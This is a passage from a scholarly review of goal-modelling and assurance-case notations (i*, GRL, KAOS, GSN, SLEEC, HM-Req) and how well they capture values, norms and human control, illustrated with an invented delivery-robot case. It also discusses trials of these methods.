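Extensions of i* for legal requirements fill much of this gap. Nomos adds legal norms to i* as separate elements. It follows the legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld in pairing one party's right with another party's duty. If a passer-by has a claim that the company delete its film of her, the company has a duty *to her* to delete it. Legal GRL brings similar ideas into GRL by letting the modeller mark elements as obligations or permissions and add preconditions and exceptions.

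With such an element, a model can show the difference between the passer-by and the pickpocket. Both rely on somebody, but only the passer-by has a claim. If the company keeps the film, it has breached a duty rather than scored badly on a quality. A language in the i* family can therefore express the "should" that Detweiler and colleagues find missing in Tropos.

The judgement that privacy is good is separate from the duty to delete film. Suppose the company deletes its own film on time and then buys footage of the same people from shops along the street. It has met the duty, and only somebody who knows the duty's purpose would see that anything is wrong. The modeller therefore needs both the duty and a value element above it.

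The robot's tracking norm also lacks the authority of a statute, which a parliament has passed and a court can interpret. If the company writes its own moral duties in the notation of Nomos, they will look as settled as legal ones, so the diagram should record who adopted them and whether the people they protect had any say.

### Privacy as a number

Because the "should" is missing, GRL's arithmetic can lead to a wrong decision. Suppose the robot company is choosing how to record what its robots do. Continuous video would record everything in front of the cameras, while event clips would cover only the seconds around an alert. The company gives equal weight to its two softgoals, accountability and privacy. The scores are invented.

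| Option | Accountability | Privacy | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous video | +75 | −50 | 12.5 |
| Event clips | +25 | −10 | 7.5 |

Continuous video comes out best in the calculation. That may be reasonable if privacy is a quantity that can be traded for other goods. But suppose the company accepts a norm that nobody should be filmed merely for walking down the street. Privacy then sets a limit, and continuous video violates it. The extra accountability does not make that acceptable.

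The first response is usually to change the weights. Event clips win when privacy counts for more than 1.25 times as much as accountability. With weights of 100 and 75, clips score 5.0 and continuous video about 3.6. But if adding sound raises the video's accountability score to 100, video scores 14.3 and wins again, although passers-by have gained nothing. A higher weight only increases the accountability needed to outweigh a loss of privacy, so it doesn't work as a limit. An extreme weight doesn't either, because it would let the slightest gain in privacy outweigh any amount of accountability, and the company may still want to choose the option with better records once both respect the limit.

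Hassine and Hassine run into the same difficulty in an example about city traffic. They give road safety an importance of 100 to reflect its "non-negotiable priority", and the speed of signal data an importance of 75. Suppose one design scores −20 on safety and 100 on speed, and another scores 20 on safety and 0 on speed. The weighted averages are 31.4 and 11.4, so the design that is worse for safety ranks higher, because a weighted average allows high scores on some goals to offset a low score on any other.

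Analysts using GRL don't have to choose by the average. Hassine and Hassine also had GPT-5.5 search for combinations of scores that bring an element up to a given threshold, or report that none exists. An analyst could similarly require a privacy score of at least −25 before comparing the averages. That would rule out continuous video and leave only clips. This gives the right verdict, as long as someone has already recognised that privacy is a limit and can defend the −25. Neither the cloud marked "privacy" nor its importance value contains this information.

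The analyst could also question why privacy is the company's softgoal. In the dependency table, the passer-by relies on the company for privacy, so the softgoal belongs to her. If the modeller moves it, continuous video scores 75 for the company and −50 for the passer-by, and GRL's per-actor average no longer combines the two. In Yu's terms, continuous video may be viable for the company but not for her. Yu leaves such decisions to the stakeholders. The company's managers can attend the meeting where the choice is made, but a passer-by who meets a robot for a few seconds will probably never hear about it.

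## What do argument notations record that goal models do not?

If the robot company rules out every option that scores below −25 on privacy, somebody has to defend that figure. The common core of i* leaves out beliefs, so it has no element for recording the defence. Safety engineers have long had to defend their judgements to regulators, and they do so in an assurance case, which is a reasoned argument, backed by evidence, that a system will work as intended in a particular setting. The best-known kind is the safety case, which Britain's offshore oil industry formally adopted after the public inquiry into the Piper Alpha platform explosion of 1988 (Porter, Habli and colleagues, 2022, *A Principles-based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems*). GSN and CAE are notations for assurance cases.

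### Toulmin's scheme and the two notations

Both notations draw on the philosopher Stephen Toulmin, who studied how people justify claims outside formal logic. In the argument "Mariam passed the company's test, so presumably she understands the robot's limits", the test result is what Toulmin calls the grounds, her understanding is the claim, and "presumably" is a qualifier. The step from grounds to claim needs a warrant, which here is that people who pass the test generally understand the robot's limits. The warrant may need backing, such as a study of how people who passed later performed. A rebuttal is a condition under which the step fails, such as Mariam having seen the questions beforehand.

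CAE has three main kinds of node: claims, which are statements about the system; evidence, which supports the claims; and arguments, which explain why the evidence is good enough. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Goal structuring notation and claim trees* likewise treats the argument as the link between documented evidence and the claim it is meant to satisfy.

GSN, which began at the University of York in the early 1990s, makes finer distinctions. The Safety-Critical Systems Club, a British community organisation, publishes the standard, and SCSC's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) defines six core elements:

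| Element | What it contains |
|---|---|
| Goal | A claim, written as a full sentence |
| Strategy | How a set of subgoals supports the goal above them |
| Solution | A reference to an item of evidence |
| Context | Information that limits or explains a claim or strategy |
| Assumption | A statement that the author deliberately leaves unsupported |
| Justification | Why the author considers a claim or strategy acceptable |

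A context or an assumption applies to the whole argument beneath the element it is attached to, but a justification applies only to that element.

A GSN strategy can connect a goal only to other goals, so it cannot explain why a test result supports the claim directly above it. An argument node in CAE can do this. A GSN author can instead attach a confidence argument, a separate argument about how much to trust a particular link or element.

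### Two meanings of "goal"

The word "goal" is easy to misread when moving between KAOS and GSN, because it means different things in each, even though the early developers of GSN borrowed from KAOS. In KAOS, "the robot halts within 2 seconds of the supervisor's order" is a state of affairs to bring about. It makes sense before anybody has built a robot, and if the brakes fail it remains a goal, though an unmet one. In GSN, the same sentence is a claim to be believed. If the brakes fail, the claim is false and the company has to stop making it.

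A KAOS modeller stops refining a goal when a single agent can be responsible for it, whereas a GSN author stops when there is evidence for it. A KAOS diagram can also show two alternative ways of meeting a goal. If two strategies appear under a GSN goal, the author relies on both. GSN allows open alternatives only in reusable templates called patterns, and the author normally has to choose between the alternatives before delivering the finished argument.

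Support is also looser in GSN than in KAOS. A GSN author who draws subgoals under a goal asserts that they are enough to establish it, but SCSC stresses that using the notation does not make the argument true. Porter and colleagues describe the support as defeasible, meaning that further information can overturn it. Defeasible support suits the step from a norm to a requirement, because a single new fact, such as a child in a doorway, can upset that step.

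### The tracing norm as an argument

An argument that the company meets the robot's tracing norm during one supervisor's shift might look like this (the details are invented):

1. Goal G1: During Mariam's shift, somebody who understands the robots' limits, and accepts being answerable for what they do, is able to stop them.
   1. Context C1: The robots are on city pavements in daylight. Their limits are those listed in the operating manual.
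   2. Strategy S1: Show that one person, Mariam, meets both halves of the norm.
      1. Goal G2: Mariam understands the robots' limits and accepts being answerable for what they do.
         1. Solution Sn1: Her written test and her signed statement of duties.
      2. Goal G3: Mariam is able to judge an alert and order a stop within 6 seconds.
         1. Solution Sn2: Her practical test, in which she did this in all 20 trials.
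         2. Defeater D1: Mariam passed the test with one robot on her screen, but on her shift she watches twelve.

Strategy S1 states that both halves of the norm have to be true of the same person. This requirement was easy to lose in the KAOS model, where different agents could each meet part of the norm.

Mariam did pass the test, but her passing with one robot is a poor reason to believe G3. SCSC warns that people easily challenge valid evidence when they should challenge how the author uses it. The defeater, D1, therefore belongs on the link between G3 and Sn2. The counter-evidence is the shift rota, which shows the twelve robots, and a cross marks the link as defeated.

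If each robot raises an alert about every 5 minutes, independently of the others, about 2 per cent of a supervisor's alerts arrive within 6 seconds of the previous one when she has one robot, and about 21 per cent when she has twelve.

The company could test Mariam again with twelve robots. If she passed, the result would defeat D1 and restore the link. If she failed, experts would have to judge what that meant for G1, because GSN has no automatic rule for this and SCSC leaves it to them. In one SCSC example, a claim with three lines of support survives the loss of one. Here the norm needs both halves, so without better evidence for G3 the company can no longer claim G1.

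An overloaded supervisor is also an obstacle in the KAOS sense, because she may fail to stop a robot. But some defeaters are not obstacles. If somebody leaked the written test, the company would have less reason to believe G2, although Mariam might still understand the robots well. A goal model has no natural way to record this kind of doubt, which is about what the company knows rather than what may go wrong on the pavement.

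### Where does a moral premise go?

The argument for G1 still lacks a moral premise, that 6 seconds is soon enough to respect the people on the pavement. A GSN author can state this premise as an assumption, a justification or a goal. Neither an assumption nor a justification needs support, though a justification counts as a reason for choosing 6 seconds. When SCSC maps GSN onto a common data model for assurance cases, it classes assumptions as "assumed" and justifications as "axiomatic". A critic can challenge the premise in any of the three forms, but the author has to defend it in advance, with subgoals or evidence beneath it, only if it is a goal. A contested moral judgement therefore belongs in a goal.

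SCSC allows the top goal to use "safe" without defining it, because the argument below shows what the author means. If a company claimed that its robots were "accountable" without defining the term, and its only evidence was a set of logs, accountability would come to mean keeping logs. Agreeing on a definition in a context element before anyone collects evidence makes it harder to narrow the meaning unnoticed to fit the evidence.

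GSN also forbids loops, so no goal may support itself, even indirectly. This rule is sensible for an argument about brakes, but it excludes the mutual support that van de Poel sees between animal welfare and space for hens. A single diagram can show the support running in either direction, but not both.

### Which principles are at the top?

*A Safety-Case Approach to the Ethics of Autonomous Vehicles* (Menon and Alexander, 2019) presents an argument whose top claim is that a self-driving vehicle behaves, and continues to behave, in a way that is ethically appropriate for its environment. Menon and Alexander leave developers to supply the ethical requirements, within the limits of human rights law. Developers must then preserve the intent of those requirements while breaking them down, show that the vehicle meets them, and deal with any new behaviour that conflicts with them. These duties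 are adapted from a British defence standard for safety arguments.

Their treatment of trade-offs starts from British safety law, which requires developers to reduce risk "as low as reasonably practicable". Several designs may pass this test but distribute the risk differently. Suppose that today's cars pose a risk of 10 to pedestrians and 4 to passengers, in invented units. One self-driving design reduces these risks to 8 and 2, and another to 6 and 4. Both designs have a total risk of 10, but the first lowers the risk equally for both groups, while the second lowers it only for pedestrians, who were at greater risk to begin with.

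Menon and Alexander offer ten "risk profiles" for recording such choices, and these two designs match the profiles they call fairness in improvement and fairness in outcome. Other profiles give priority to the most likely accidents, the deadliest ones, or those that harm a particular group such as children. A profile records which choice the developers made but does not prove it right. Some motives in their examples are self-interested, such as avoiding the bad publicity of being the first company whose vehicle injures a child. They insist that a developer who puts passengers before pedestrians must make this clear to both, and a pedestrian could hardly discover it from an object detector's settings.

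Burr and Leslie's *Ethical Assurance* (2021) extends the method from vehicles to data-driven technologies in general. A team follows a model of the project's life cycle, building the argument in phases as it designs, develops and deploys the system. Burr and Leslie also discuss how to evaluate evidence for normative claims, which have no equivalent of a brake test. They mention sustainability, accountability, transparency, fairness and explainability among the principles that existing assessment methods try to put into practice.

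The top claim in Porter and colleagues' pattern is that using a system for its intended purpose and in its intended context will be ethically acceptable. A context element defines "ethically acceptable" to mean that the people affected could not reasonably reject the decision to deploy the system, a test taken from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon. One person's refusal to accept the decision does not by itself defeat the claim, because the refusal may be unreasonable.

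Below the top claim are four principles familiar from medical ethics: justice, beneficence (doing good), non-maleficence (doing no unjustified harm) and respect for human autonomy. Transparency supports the others. Justice has priority in the structure. The arguments for the other three principles each produce a table, showing which groups benefit, which bear risk and whose autonomy the system constrains. The justice argument uses the three tables to ask whether the overall distribution is fair, in three steps:

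1. Remove unacceptable combinations of roles. No group may bear only risk, people who bear risk for a minimal benefit must get compensation, and nobody's autonomy may be unduly constrained.
2. Check that the system does not entrench existing inequalities. In their imagined robo-taxi service, for example, disabled users might miss out on a convenience that everyone else enjoys.
3. Bring together specialists and the affected groups, or representatives they trust. They go back and forth between intuitive judgements, ethical principles and practical facts, adjusting the plan until no party has to make an unpalatable compromise. This is a version of John Rawls's "reflective equilibrium".

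For the delivery robot, GRL's arithmetic ranked continuous video highest because the company's gain in accountability outweighed the loss of privacy. The first step blocks that trade-off. Under its rule about roles, the service would be unacceptable if passers-by were filmed and got nothing in return, however useful the video was to the company. The company could answer that passers-by benefit from cleaner air if the robots replace vans, but it would need evidence of that, and the groups in the third step would still have to accept the trade-off.

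Porter and colleagues include human control under respect for autonomy. One claim is that the system responds to features of the world that the people it affects would endorse. For instance, a lone passenger at night might not want the robo-taxi to stop for a drunken stag party. This resembles tracking, but it concerns the reasons of passengers and pedestrians, whereas the delivery robot's norm covers only the supervisor's reasons. Another claim is that people can physically stop the system and have enough time, knowledge and skill to do so effectively. This covers the part of the tracing norm about the ability to act, but not the part about answerability. Porter and colleagues leave responsibility to a separate argument, which they expect to connect to this one eventually.

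They illustrate the pattern only with the imagined taxis, and they say its main practical weakness is that it is unclear how to measure things like psychological harm or constraints on autonomy. The parties also make the hardest trade-offs in a meeting rather than in the diagram. GSN can record that they agreed and cite the minutes, but a critic may still argue that the richest party dominated the discussion.

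### Joining an argument to a goal model

An engineer can use a goal model and an argument together. *Exploring the Impact of Software Requirements on System-Wide Goals* (Lockerbie, Maiden and colleagues, 2012) combines i* with satisfaction arguments, which show why a machine's specified behaviour, together with facts and assumptions about its surroundings, is enough to meet a requirement. These arguments have much the same form as the completeness condition in KAOS, but analysts can write them in ordinary language.

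Satisfaction arguments were added to i* models because of earlier projects in air traffic management. When analysts there drew an i* link from a means to an end, they relied on many assumptions that the link did not show. Labels such as "help" and "hurt" were too crude, and drawing every assumption as a separate belief would have cluttered the diagram. Analysts now attach a satisfaction argument to the links that lead to a goal, and ask whether the means and the assumptions are sufficient for the end and whether each is necessary. A goal that one system achieves can be an assumption in the argument for another, so analysts can trace the effects of a change from actor to actor.

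An analyst could attach an argument to the link between the robot's stop button and the safety of passers-by. The argument would be that the robot halts within 2 seconds of an order (specification) and the supervisor rarely has two alerts at once (assumption). If the company then gives the supervisor twelve robots, the button still works as specified, but the assumption fails, and the analyst can see which goal is in danger.

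Lockerbie and colleagues tried the method on a tool for detecting aircraft that stray into controlled airspace and on changes to Britain's system for reporting HIV and AIDS patients. They report that analysts found the combination usable and useful, and that it could handle large systems. The evaluation was not independent, because the research team included staff of both the air traffic service and the health agency. Still, the studies show that the two kinds of model can work together on real projects. The system-wide goals were mainly safety and accuracy, which are less contentious than fairness or privacy.

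### Does the author only look for support?

Critics of assurance cases object that an engineer who starts with "the system is acceptable" and looks for support will tend to find it. One example is the safety case for the RAF's Nimrod aircraft. In 2006 a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the people who prepared the safety case had widely assumed that the aircraft was safe anyway. A diagram can make this problem worse, because a link that rests on a thorough trial looks the same as one that rests on a hunch.

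Under SCSC's GSN standard, authors and reviewers should examine an argument critically to remove bias, preferably by looking for challenges to it. The standard gives the example of an imaginary insulin pump whose design documents might no longer be accurate because a patient has altered the pump. One claim in reply is that patients are generally responsible and nobody has reported tampering. Another is that the pump's own checks would probably detect it. The first claim is weak, since people who tamper with a pump may well not report it. Because the argument states the claims separately, a reviewer can reject the first and still consider the second, which would be harder if both were in one paragraph of reassurance.

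This answer is convincing for weak inferences, as long as the challenges remain on record. But SCSC allows a diagram to show only the outcome of a debate. The robot company could reword G3 as "Mariam is able to send a stop order", which her practical test supports however many robots she watches, and redraw the diagram without D1. A later reader would not know that anyone had raised the problem or that the claim had become weaker. Publishing successive versions of the diagram would help. LOTI's *More than a checklist exercise* describes a platform for "trustworthy and ethical assurance" that hosts assurance cases where people outside the project can read them.

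Which defeaters are found also depends on who looks for them. Supervisors who have worked a busy shift are more likely to think of D1 than the manager who wrote the test. For their justice argument, Porter and colleagues recommend including an independent participant, such as an ethicist, and adequately representing the most vulnerable people who bear the risk. These participants can raise objections that the argument's author does not want to find, and including a symbol for defeaters in the notation does not ensure that anyone will raise them.

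### GSN and CAE under the five tests

In an argument notation, a claim can state a value directly, although norms and requirements also appear as claims, so a reader has to tell the three apart by their wording. "Privacy is worth respecting" makes no sense as a KAOS goal, because it is not a state that anyone could bring about, but a GSN author can assert it and argue for it. Porter and colleagues, for example, include a separate argument that their principles are a plausible basis for judging a system.

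CAE and GSN are both strongest at recording the reasons for a step in an argument. CAE records them in argument nodes, and GSN in strategies, justifications and confidence arguments. An author can still leave most of these out, since GSN allows a goal to rest directly on subgoals or evidence without explanation.

GSN handles context well too. If the company moves its robots into hospital corridors, C1 no longer applies, and everything beneath G1 needs review.

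Conflicts between values are harder to show. A "challenges" link connects a claim with a reason to doubt it, but privacy and accountability can conflict without either being a reason to doubt the other. The author can include a claim for each value and a third claim that the balance between them is acceptable. The diagram then records the outcome but may not show what was given up in privacy or accountability. The tables of Porter and colleagues show this better, but they are separate documents that the diagram refers to.

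Neither notation has an element for people. Mariam's name appears only in the text of the elements in the robot's argument, which has no link that commits her to anything, as a KAOS responsibility link would. The company could require a manager to sign the finished argument. The signature would show who vouches for it, but that manager may not be the person who has to answer when a robot hurts somebody.

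## What have trials of these methods shown?

The delivery robot example illustrates what the notations can express, but it is invented, so researchers need trials to find out whether the notations help anybody. Several groups have run trials, but on easier questions than whether people end up with more control over a machine. For instance, they have tested whether software can find conflicts between rules and whether novices can read the symbols.

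### A patient changes her mind

Detweiler and colleagues wanted goal models to have a separate element for values. *Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems* (Silva Junior, Marsso and colleagues, 2026) comes close to this by adding normative goals to a goal model, alongside functional goals (what the system does) and adaptation goals (how it adjusts when circumstances change). It then translates the model into rules and uses a solver to search for situations in which the rules conflict.

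The test case is a network of sensors that a patient wears so that a central hub can detect medical emergencies. The patient can consent to full or partial monitoring and can change her mind while the network is running.

The rules are written in SLEEC, a language whose name stands for social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural. A rule has the form "when trigger then response". The word "within" adds a deadline and "unless" adds an exception. One rule requires the network to explain any change in its behaviour within 2 minutes of making it. The language stays close to English so that doctors, lawyers and ethicists can review the rules.

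The solver looks for two kinds of conflict. In a vacuous conflict, triggering one rule always leads to another being violated. In a situational conflict, this happens only in some situations. Suppose a high-risk patient asks the network to stop monitoring her, asks for privacy and does not consent to it alerting anyone. One rule requires the network to notify her caregiver and another forbids it. KAOS defines conflict in much the same way, so the solver could also find the robot's conflict over stopping on a road crossing, if somebody had written both rules down.

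### What the consent goal forbids

Each normative goal comes with a form to fill in. These are some of the entries for the goal called Vital Signs Consent:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Source | Healthcare and data-protection regulations; medical ethics |
| Principle | Autonomy |
| Proxy | Assent or consent |
| Context event | The system meets the user |
| Condition | Somebody has explained the purpose and protocol, and the patient consents to full tracking |
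| Event | The system has obtained consent to full tracking |
| Definition | Restrict monitoring to the vital signs that the patient has authorised |

This form separates values from norms better than KAOS does. A reader can see that autonomy is the value, that the definition states a norm, and that the norm comes from law and medical ethics. But it has no field for who holds the value or who is accountable if the network breaks the norm.

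The form also contains a formula:

∀s ∈ Sensors: (ConsentStatus = Full ∧ s ∉ AuthorizedSensors) ⇒ ¬Monitor(s)

As printed, the formula means that if a patient has given full consent but has not authorised a particular sensor, the network does not monitor her with that sensor. It does not cover partial consent, where she most needs the protection. Suppose a patient agrees only to have her pulse measured, but the network also records her temperature. Her consent is partial, so the left side of the formula is false and the formula as a whole is true, which means it does not forbid the recording. Deleting "ConsentStatus = Full" would fix this.

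This may be only a slip, but a search for conflicts is poorly suited to catching slips of this kind. The solver detects rules that cannot all be satisfied together, and a rule that requires too little does not create such a conflict, so someone who knows what the rule is for has to notice the gap.

The translation into SLEEC follows fixed templates:

| Part of the model | Resulting rule, in words |
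|---|---|
| Goal to achieve | When the context event occurs and the condition holds, then the event follows |
| Goal to maintain | The event and the condition hold while the context event does |
| Start of a task | When the triggering event occurs and the precondition holds, then start the task |
| Work on a task | When the task has started, then pursue it within the time limit |
| End of a task | When the task has had its intended result, then record it as achieved, and otherwise report a failure |
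| Obstacle to a task | When the obstacle occurs, then do not pursue the task |

The template for goals to achieve turns the consent goal into roughly this rule: when the system meets a patient who understands the purpose and consents to full tracking, it obtains her consent to full tracking. The template uses neither the definition nor the formula, so the rule does not restrict monitoring. The rules include the restriction only if the modeller also enters it as an obstacle to some task. A reviewer who approved the form might reasonably believe that the solver had checked the restriction stated in it.

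### How three people settled the conflict

In this case the modeller had entered such an obstacle. Under one rule, the network must not pursue outdoor tracking once it has switched to partial consent. Under another, it must be pursuing outdoor tracking within 300 seconds of the tracking starting. Suppose the patient leaves home at noon, outdoor tracking starts, and she switches to partial consent at two minutes past. The network must then be tracking her by five past, but it is also forbidden to track her. The solver reported this conflict and named both rules.

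According to Silva Junior and colleagues, resolving such a conflict requires both technical and non-technical stakeholders. The three participants in the session they report were two experts in requirements engineering and the engineer of the sensor network. They do not report that any patient, doctor or lawyer took part.

The participants had the goal model and the solver's diagnosis in front of them. Nobody could switch off the physical sensors without compromising the system, and the engineer added that stopping them would undermine the network's main function. The group therefore ruled out halting the monitoring or merely reporting a failure. It removed the limit on outdoor tracking and agreed that when the patient switches to partial consent, the network will anonymise her data and change how it transmits them.

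The group removed the conflict by giving up one side of it. The original rules stopped outdoor tracking when a patient switched to partial consent, whereas the new ones let it continue but say the data should not identify her. In van de Poel's terms, the group replaced privacy as control over one's data with something closer to privacy as secrecy. That may be a defensible conception of privacy, but the principle on the form was autonomy, and anonymity does little for the autonomy of a patient who does not want to be tracked on her walks. Anonymity is also hard to combine with detecting emergencies, since somebody has to know whose heart is failing.

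The group did face a real constraint on the sensors, and a patient might well accept the compromise if somebody explained it to her, which is a good reason to ask her. Silva Junior and colleagues distinguish "hard" ethics, such as safety, which nobody may negotiate away, from "soft" ethics, such as privacy and autonomy, which allow trade-offs. But the form lists data-protection regulations among the sources of the consent goal, and a design team cannot negotiate away a legal duty. A lawyer in the room could have told the group how much of the goal was negotiable.

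Silva Junior and colleagues call their evaluation preliminary. It covers one system, in scenarios that researchers had already explored with an earlier version of the tool. It shows that the method can find a conflict between a patient's choice and a system's function, and that the diagnosis gives people something specific to discuss. Nobody tried to settle the same conflict without the goal model, so the study cannot show that the model changed or improved the decision.

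### A score for disagreement

*HM-Req* (Pfister, Breu and Vierhauser, 2026) is a framework for requirements that involve monitoring people. Such monitoring also matters for human control, because a company has to monitor its supervisors to know whether they decide within 6 seconds. The paper begins with a factory where a system tracks workers by GPS while they are in dangerous areas. This protects the workers, but a manager could also use the data to reprimand anyone who seems slow.

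An engineer first writes the requirement in a controlled natural language, which is English with a limited set of verbs and a fixed sentence structure. Each requirement ends with a list of the stakeholders it concerns. Each stakeholder then chooses a value from a list of 56 by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz and adds a sentence of explanation. The values are grouped into ten broad types, such as security, power and self-direction. Schwartz arranged them in a circle, in which neighbouring values go well together and opposite values tend to conflict.

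The conflict score is the distance between two people's values on a two-dimensional map of this circle, scaled so that 0 means no conflict and 1 means the greatest possible conflict. In the factory example, the worker chooses freedom because he does not want anyone to identify him while the system tracks him. The manager chooses authority because he wants to find out who is accountable after an accident. Their score is 0.55, in the top quarter of all possible scores. The product owner wants to protect the workers' health, and the score between her and the manager is about 0.27.

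Pfister and colleagues call the score a "naïve baseline" for deciding which conflicts to discuss first and warn that a low score does not rule out a conflict. They lacked Schwartz's underlying data, so they used distances on the map. They also say that only studies of real projects could establish whether the score detects conflicts effectively.

The score also has a problem that better data would not solve. It depends only on the two values, not on the requirement. If the worker and the manager attached freedom and authority to a rule about the colour of helmets, their score would still be 0.55. Two passers-by who both chose privacy would score 0 even if one wanted the robot's recordings deleted and the other wanted a copy. The sentences of explanation would reveal that disagreement, so they may be more useful than the score.

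The manager's explanation is about accountability, but he classified it under power. If he had chosen a value closer to freedom on the map, the same wish would have scored lower. An engineer who relied on the score might then have moved on to another requirement.

### What did people and datasets say about HM-Req?

Most of the validation concerns the language rather than the score. The researchers went through 1,596 requirements from five public datasets and found 117 that involved monitoring people. They used 92 to develop the language and kept 25 for testing. Later they added 84 requirements from other datasets and 20 for a drone system.

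| Test set | Requirements | Fully expressible | Partly | Not at all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held back from the five datasets | 25 | 19 | 6 | 0 |
| Other datasets | 84 | 66 | 15 | 3 |
| Drone system | 20 | 13 | 7 | 0 |

The paper reports that the language could at least partly capture about 96.4 per cent of all the test requirements, but that figure is 81 out of 84, which covers only the second set. The drone results need more caution. The drone system is real, but its published requirements included no explicit ones for monitoring people, so the researchers had a language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, write 20. Experts who knew the system accepted 10 unchanged and 4 after small changes. They rejected the other 6, and the researchers wrote replacements.

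In one of the partial cases, the language could not express "during the night", although the time of day may decide whether it is acceptable to monitor someone. Another requirement was that a vendor "shall be subject to" certain terms, which the researchers had to change to say that the vendor shall ensure compliance with them. A vendor that fails to comply violates both versions, but the new one describes only what the vendor has to do. It omits the reason anyone may hold the vendor to the terms, which is that the vendor is bound by them.

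Seventeen people took a survey, including eight researchers and six requirements or software engineers. They rewrote two requirements in the new language, looked at a dashboard with the conflict scores and rated both. Sixteen thought it quite or extremely likely that the dashboard would make potential conflicts easier to detect. The researchers had emailed people in the field and asked them to forward the invitation to interested colleagues, so the sample probably over-represents people who already cared about the subject. More importantly, the participants only predicted that the dashboard would help, and nobody counted how many conflicts they detected. Nearly all agreed that the language would be easy to learn, but several had trouble writing correct sentences in it.

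One participant suggested that a team should be able to accept a conflict formally and record its reasons. This would preserve the reason for a compromise, which a bare counts-as statement omits. In a separate interview, an expert with drone experience asked for requirements about the feedback a person receives. A pilot who sends a drone to a certain point wants an acknowledgement that the drone will do that "and not something else". The robot's five requirements also lack this feedback. They limit the time between the supervisor's order and the halt, but none requires the robot to acknowledge the order, so for up to 2 seconds she cannot know whether to try something else.

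### Reading values out of a model, and building them in

Other researchers worked in the opposite direction, looking for values in existing goal models. The models described three large trial applications and contained functional goals, quality goals and emotional goals, which concern how people want to feel. The researchers found nine of Schwartz's ten types of value in them, mostly in the emotional goals. Security and self-direction together accounted for almost 45 per cent of the values identified, compared with 20 per cent if the values had been spread evenly over the ten types.

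This result gives modest support to van de Poel's idea that an analyst can work up from a design to the values behind it. Schwartz meant his ten types to cover human values in general, so finding nine of them in a large model is less surprising than finding only two or three would be. Finding a value in a model also does not show that the finished application respected it.

The finding about emotional goals is more useful. A KAOS modeller who wants clear-cut tests will tend to leave out a goal such as "the patient feels in control", or reduce it to something measurable, such as a button. If values are mostly found in such goals, the modeller may begin the analysis having already discarded much of the evidence of what people care about.

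In *Continual Human Value Analysis in Software Development*, Perera, Mussbacher and colleagues (2020) link values to goal models. As Pfister and colleagues describe the method, analysts connect requirements to Schwartz's values by positive or negative links, then evaluate how far a combination of design choices satisfies each stakeholder's values. They refine the values as the work goes on. Evaluating each stakeholder separately, as GRL does with its scores for each actor, keeps one stakeholder's gain from hiding another's loss. However, a negative link doesn't show whether the loss wrongs anybody.

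In *Supporting value-aware software engineering through traceability and value tactics*, Wohlrab, Herrmann and colleagues (2024) want to give designers a catalogue of value tactics, which are ready-made design decisions that support particular values. Software architects already have similar catalogues for qualities such as reliability. One reliability tactic is to have a device send out a regular "heartbeat" signal so that others can tell it is still running. In an invented chat application, "keep user information private by default" is a value tactic for privacy, and "provide explicit information about the use of AI" is one for honesty.

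Between the values and the tactics, the team creates personas, which are fictional but realistic users. If two values conflict, the team assigns them to different personas so that each persona is consistent. This keeps both values, but it turns a conflict within one person into a conflict between two. The official in Detweiler's flood-risk workshop had reasons both to want and not to want figures on uncertainty. With two personas, the team would have to choose which one to please, when the problem was how to help one person who had both sets of reasons.

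The tactics are supposed to be valid for more than one system, which is doubtful. One tactic for honesty is to make transactions anonymous, so that people can give their opinions without fear of repercussions. Reviewers in the conference system valued anonymity for much the same reason, but authors objected to it. So whether anonymity serves honesty depends on how people use it in a given setting. Wohlrab and colleagues envisage a short description of each tactic, covering its effects on other values and what to consider when applying it. Such a description could record this dependence, but designers would need to read it and not just the tactic's name.

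This vision paper includes no trial. It lists how the approach affects the development and use of software among its questions for future research.

### Can people read the diagrams?

A goal model can help the people it concerns only if they, or somebody acting for them, can read it. In *Visual syntax does matter*, Moody, Heymans and Matulevičius (2010) examined i* symbol by symbol, using a theory of what makes a visual notation quick, easy and accurate to read. One of the theory's nine principles is that each symbol should have exactly one meaning.

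They counted 31 kinds of element and link in i* but only 16 distinct symbols. Two symbols duplicated others, and in 17 cases, all involving links, a symbol was reused for an additional meaning (31 + 2 − 17 = 16). The nine kinds of contribution link, for instance, differed only in a word such as "help" or "hurt". The later iStar 2.0 has only four kinds, but readers still tell them apart by the word. On a diagram of the robot, the links showing that video helps accountability and hurts privacy would be identical arrows labelled "help" and "hurt".

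Two of the weaknesses they found affect human control directly:

- A dependency has a letter D on each side, and the reader has to work out which way the letters point to see who relies on whom. In the robot example, the supervisor relies on the company for a manageable number of robots. Somebody who read the link backwards would think that the company was relying on her for it, and might blame her for the staffing.
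- The symbol for an agent has a straight line near the top, and the symbol for a role has a curved line near the bottom. Moody and colleagues say that people often confuse the two in practice. This is the only visible difference between Mariam, whom the company could hold to account, and the job of supervisor, which is not a person at all.

The researchers predicted that readers will make mistakes, but they based this on analysis, not an experiment. They say they had not tested their suggested improvements.

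In a later series of experiments, Caire and colleagues compared the standard i* symbols with a set designed by experts and two sets based on drawings by novices. People had to guess what each symbol meant without any explanation. They recognised significantly more symbols, and made fewer errors, when a symbol's appearance suggested its meaning. *On the Impact of Semantic Transparency on Understanding and Reviewing Social Goal Models* (Santos, Gralha and colleagues, 2025) summarises these experiments.

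But people who use a goal model see whole diagrams, usually with a key that explains the symbols. Santos and colleagues therefore took the best-recognised symbol for each element and tested the new set on complete diagrams with a key beside them. Their 57 participants were mostly students, and few knew i*. The standard symbols were given to 27 participants and the new ones to 30. Participants watched a video of about 7 minutes explaining the language, and an eye-tracker recorded where they looked during the tasks. These included answering a question about a diagram and finding defects that the researchers had planted in one.

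| Measure | Standard symbols | New symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the correct elements that participants named in the question task | 0.722 | 0.678 |
| Share of the elements they named that were correct | 0.653 | 0.525 |
| Share of the planted defects that they found | 0.048 | 0.067 |

None of these differences was statistically significant, so the study gives no evidence that clearer symbols make people more accurate, but it does not rule out a difference. Technical problems and the design of the study left only 12 people with usable answers for each task in the standard group. For the share of named elements that were correct, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 10 percentage points in favour of the new symbols to about 35 points in favour of the standard ones. The groups also took part at different times, and the researchers did not assign people to them at random.

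According to the abstract, the new symbols required significantly less visual effort, but this depended on the task. When answering questions, participants looked across at the key about 118 times with the new symbols and 165 times with the standard ones. When searching for defects, they did so about 141 times with the new symbols and 84 times with the standard ones.

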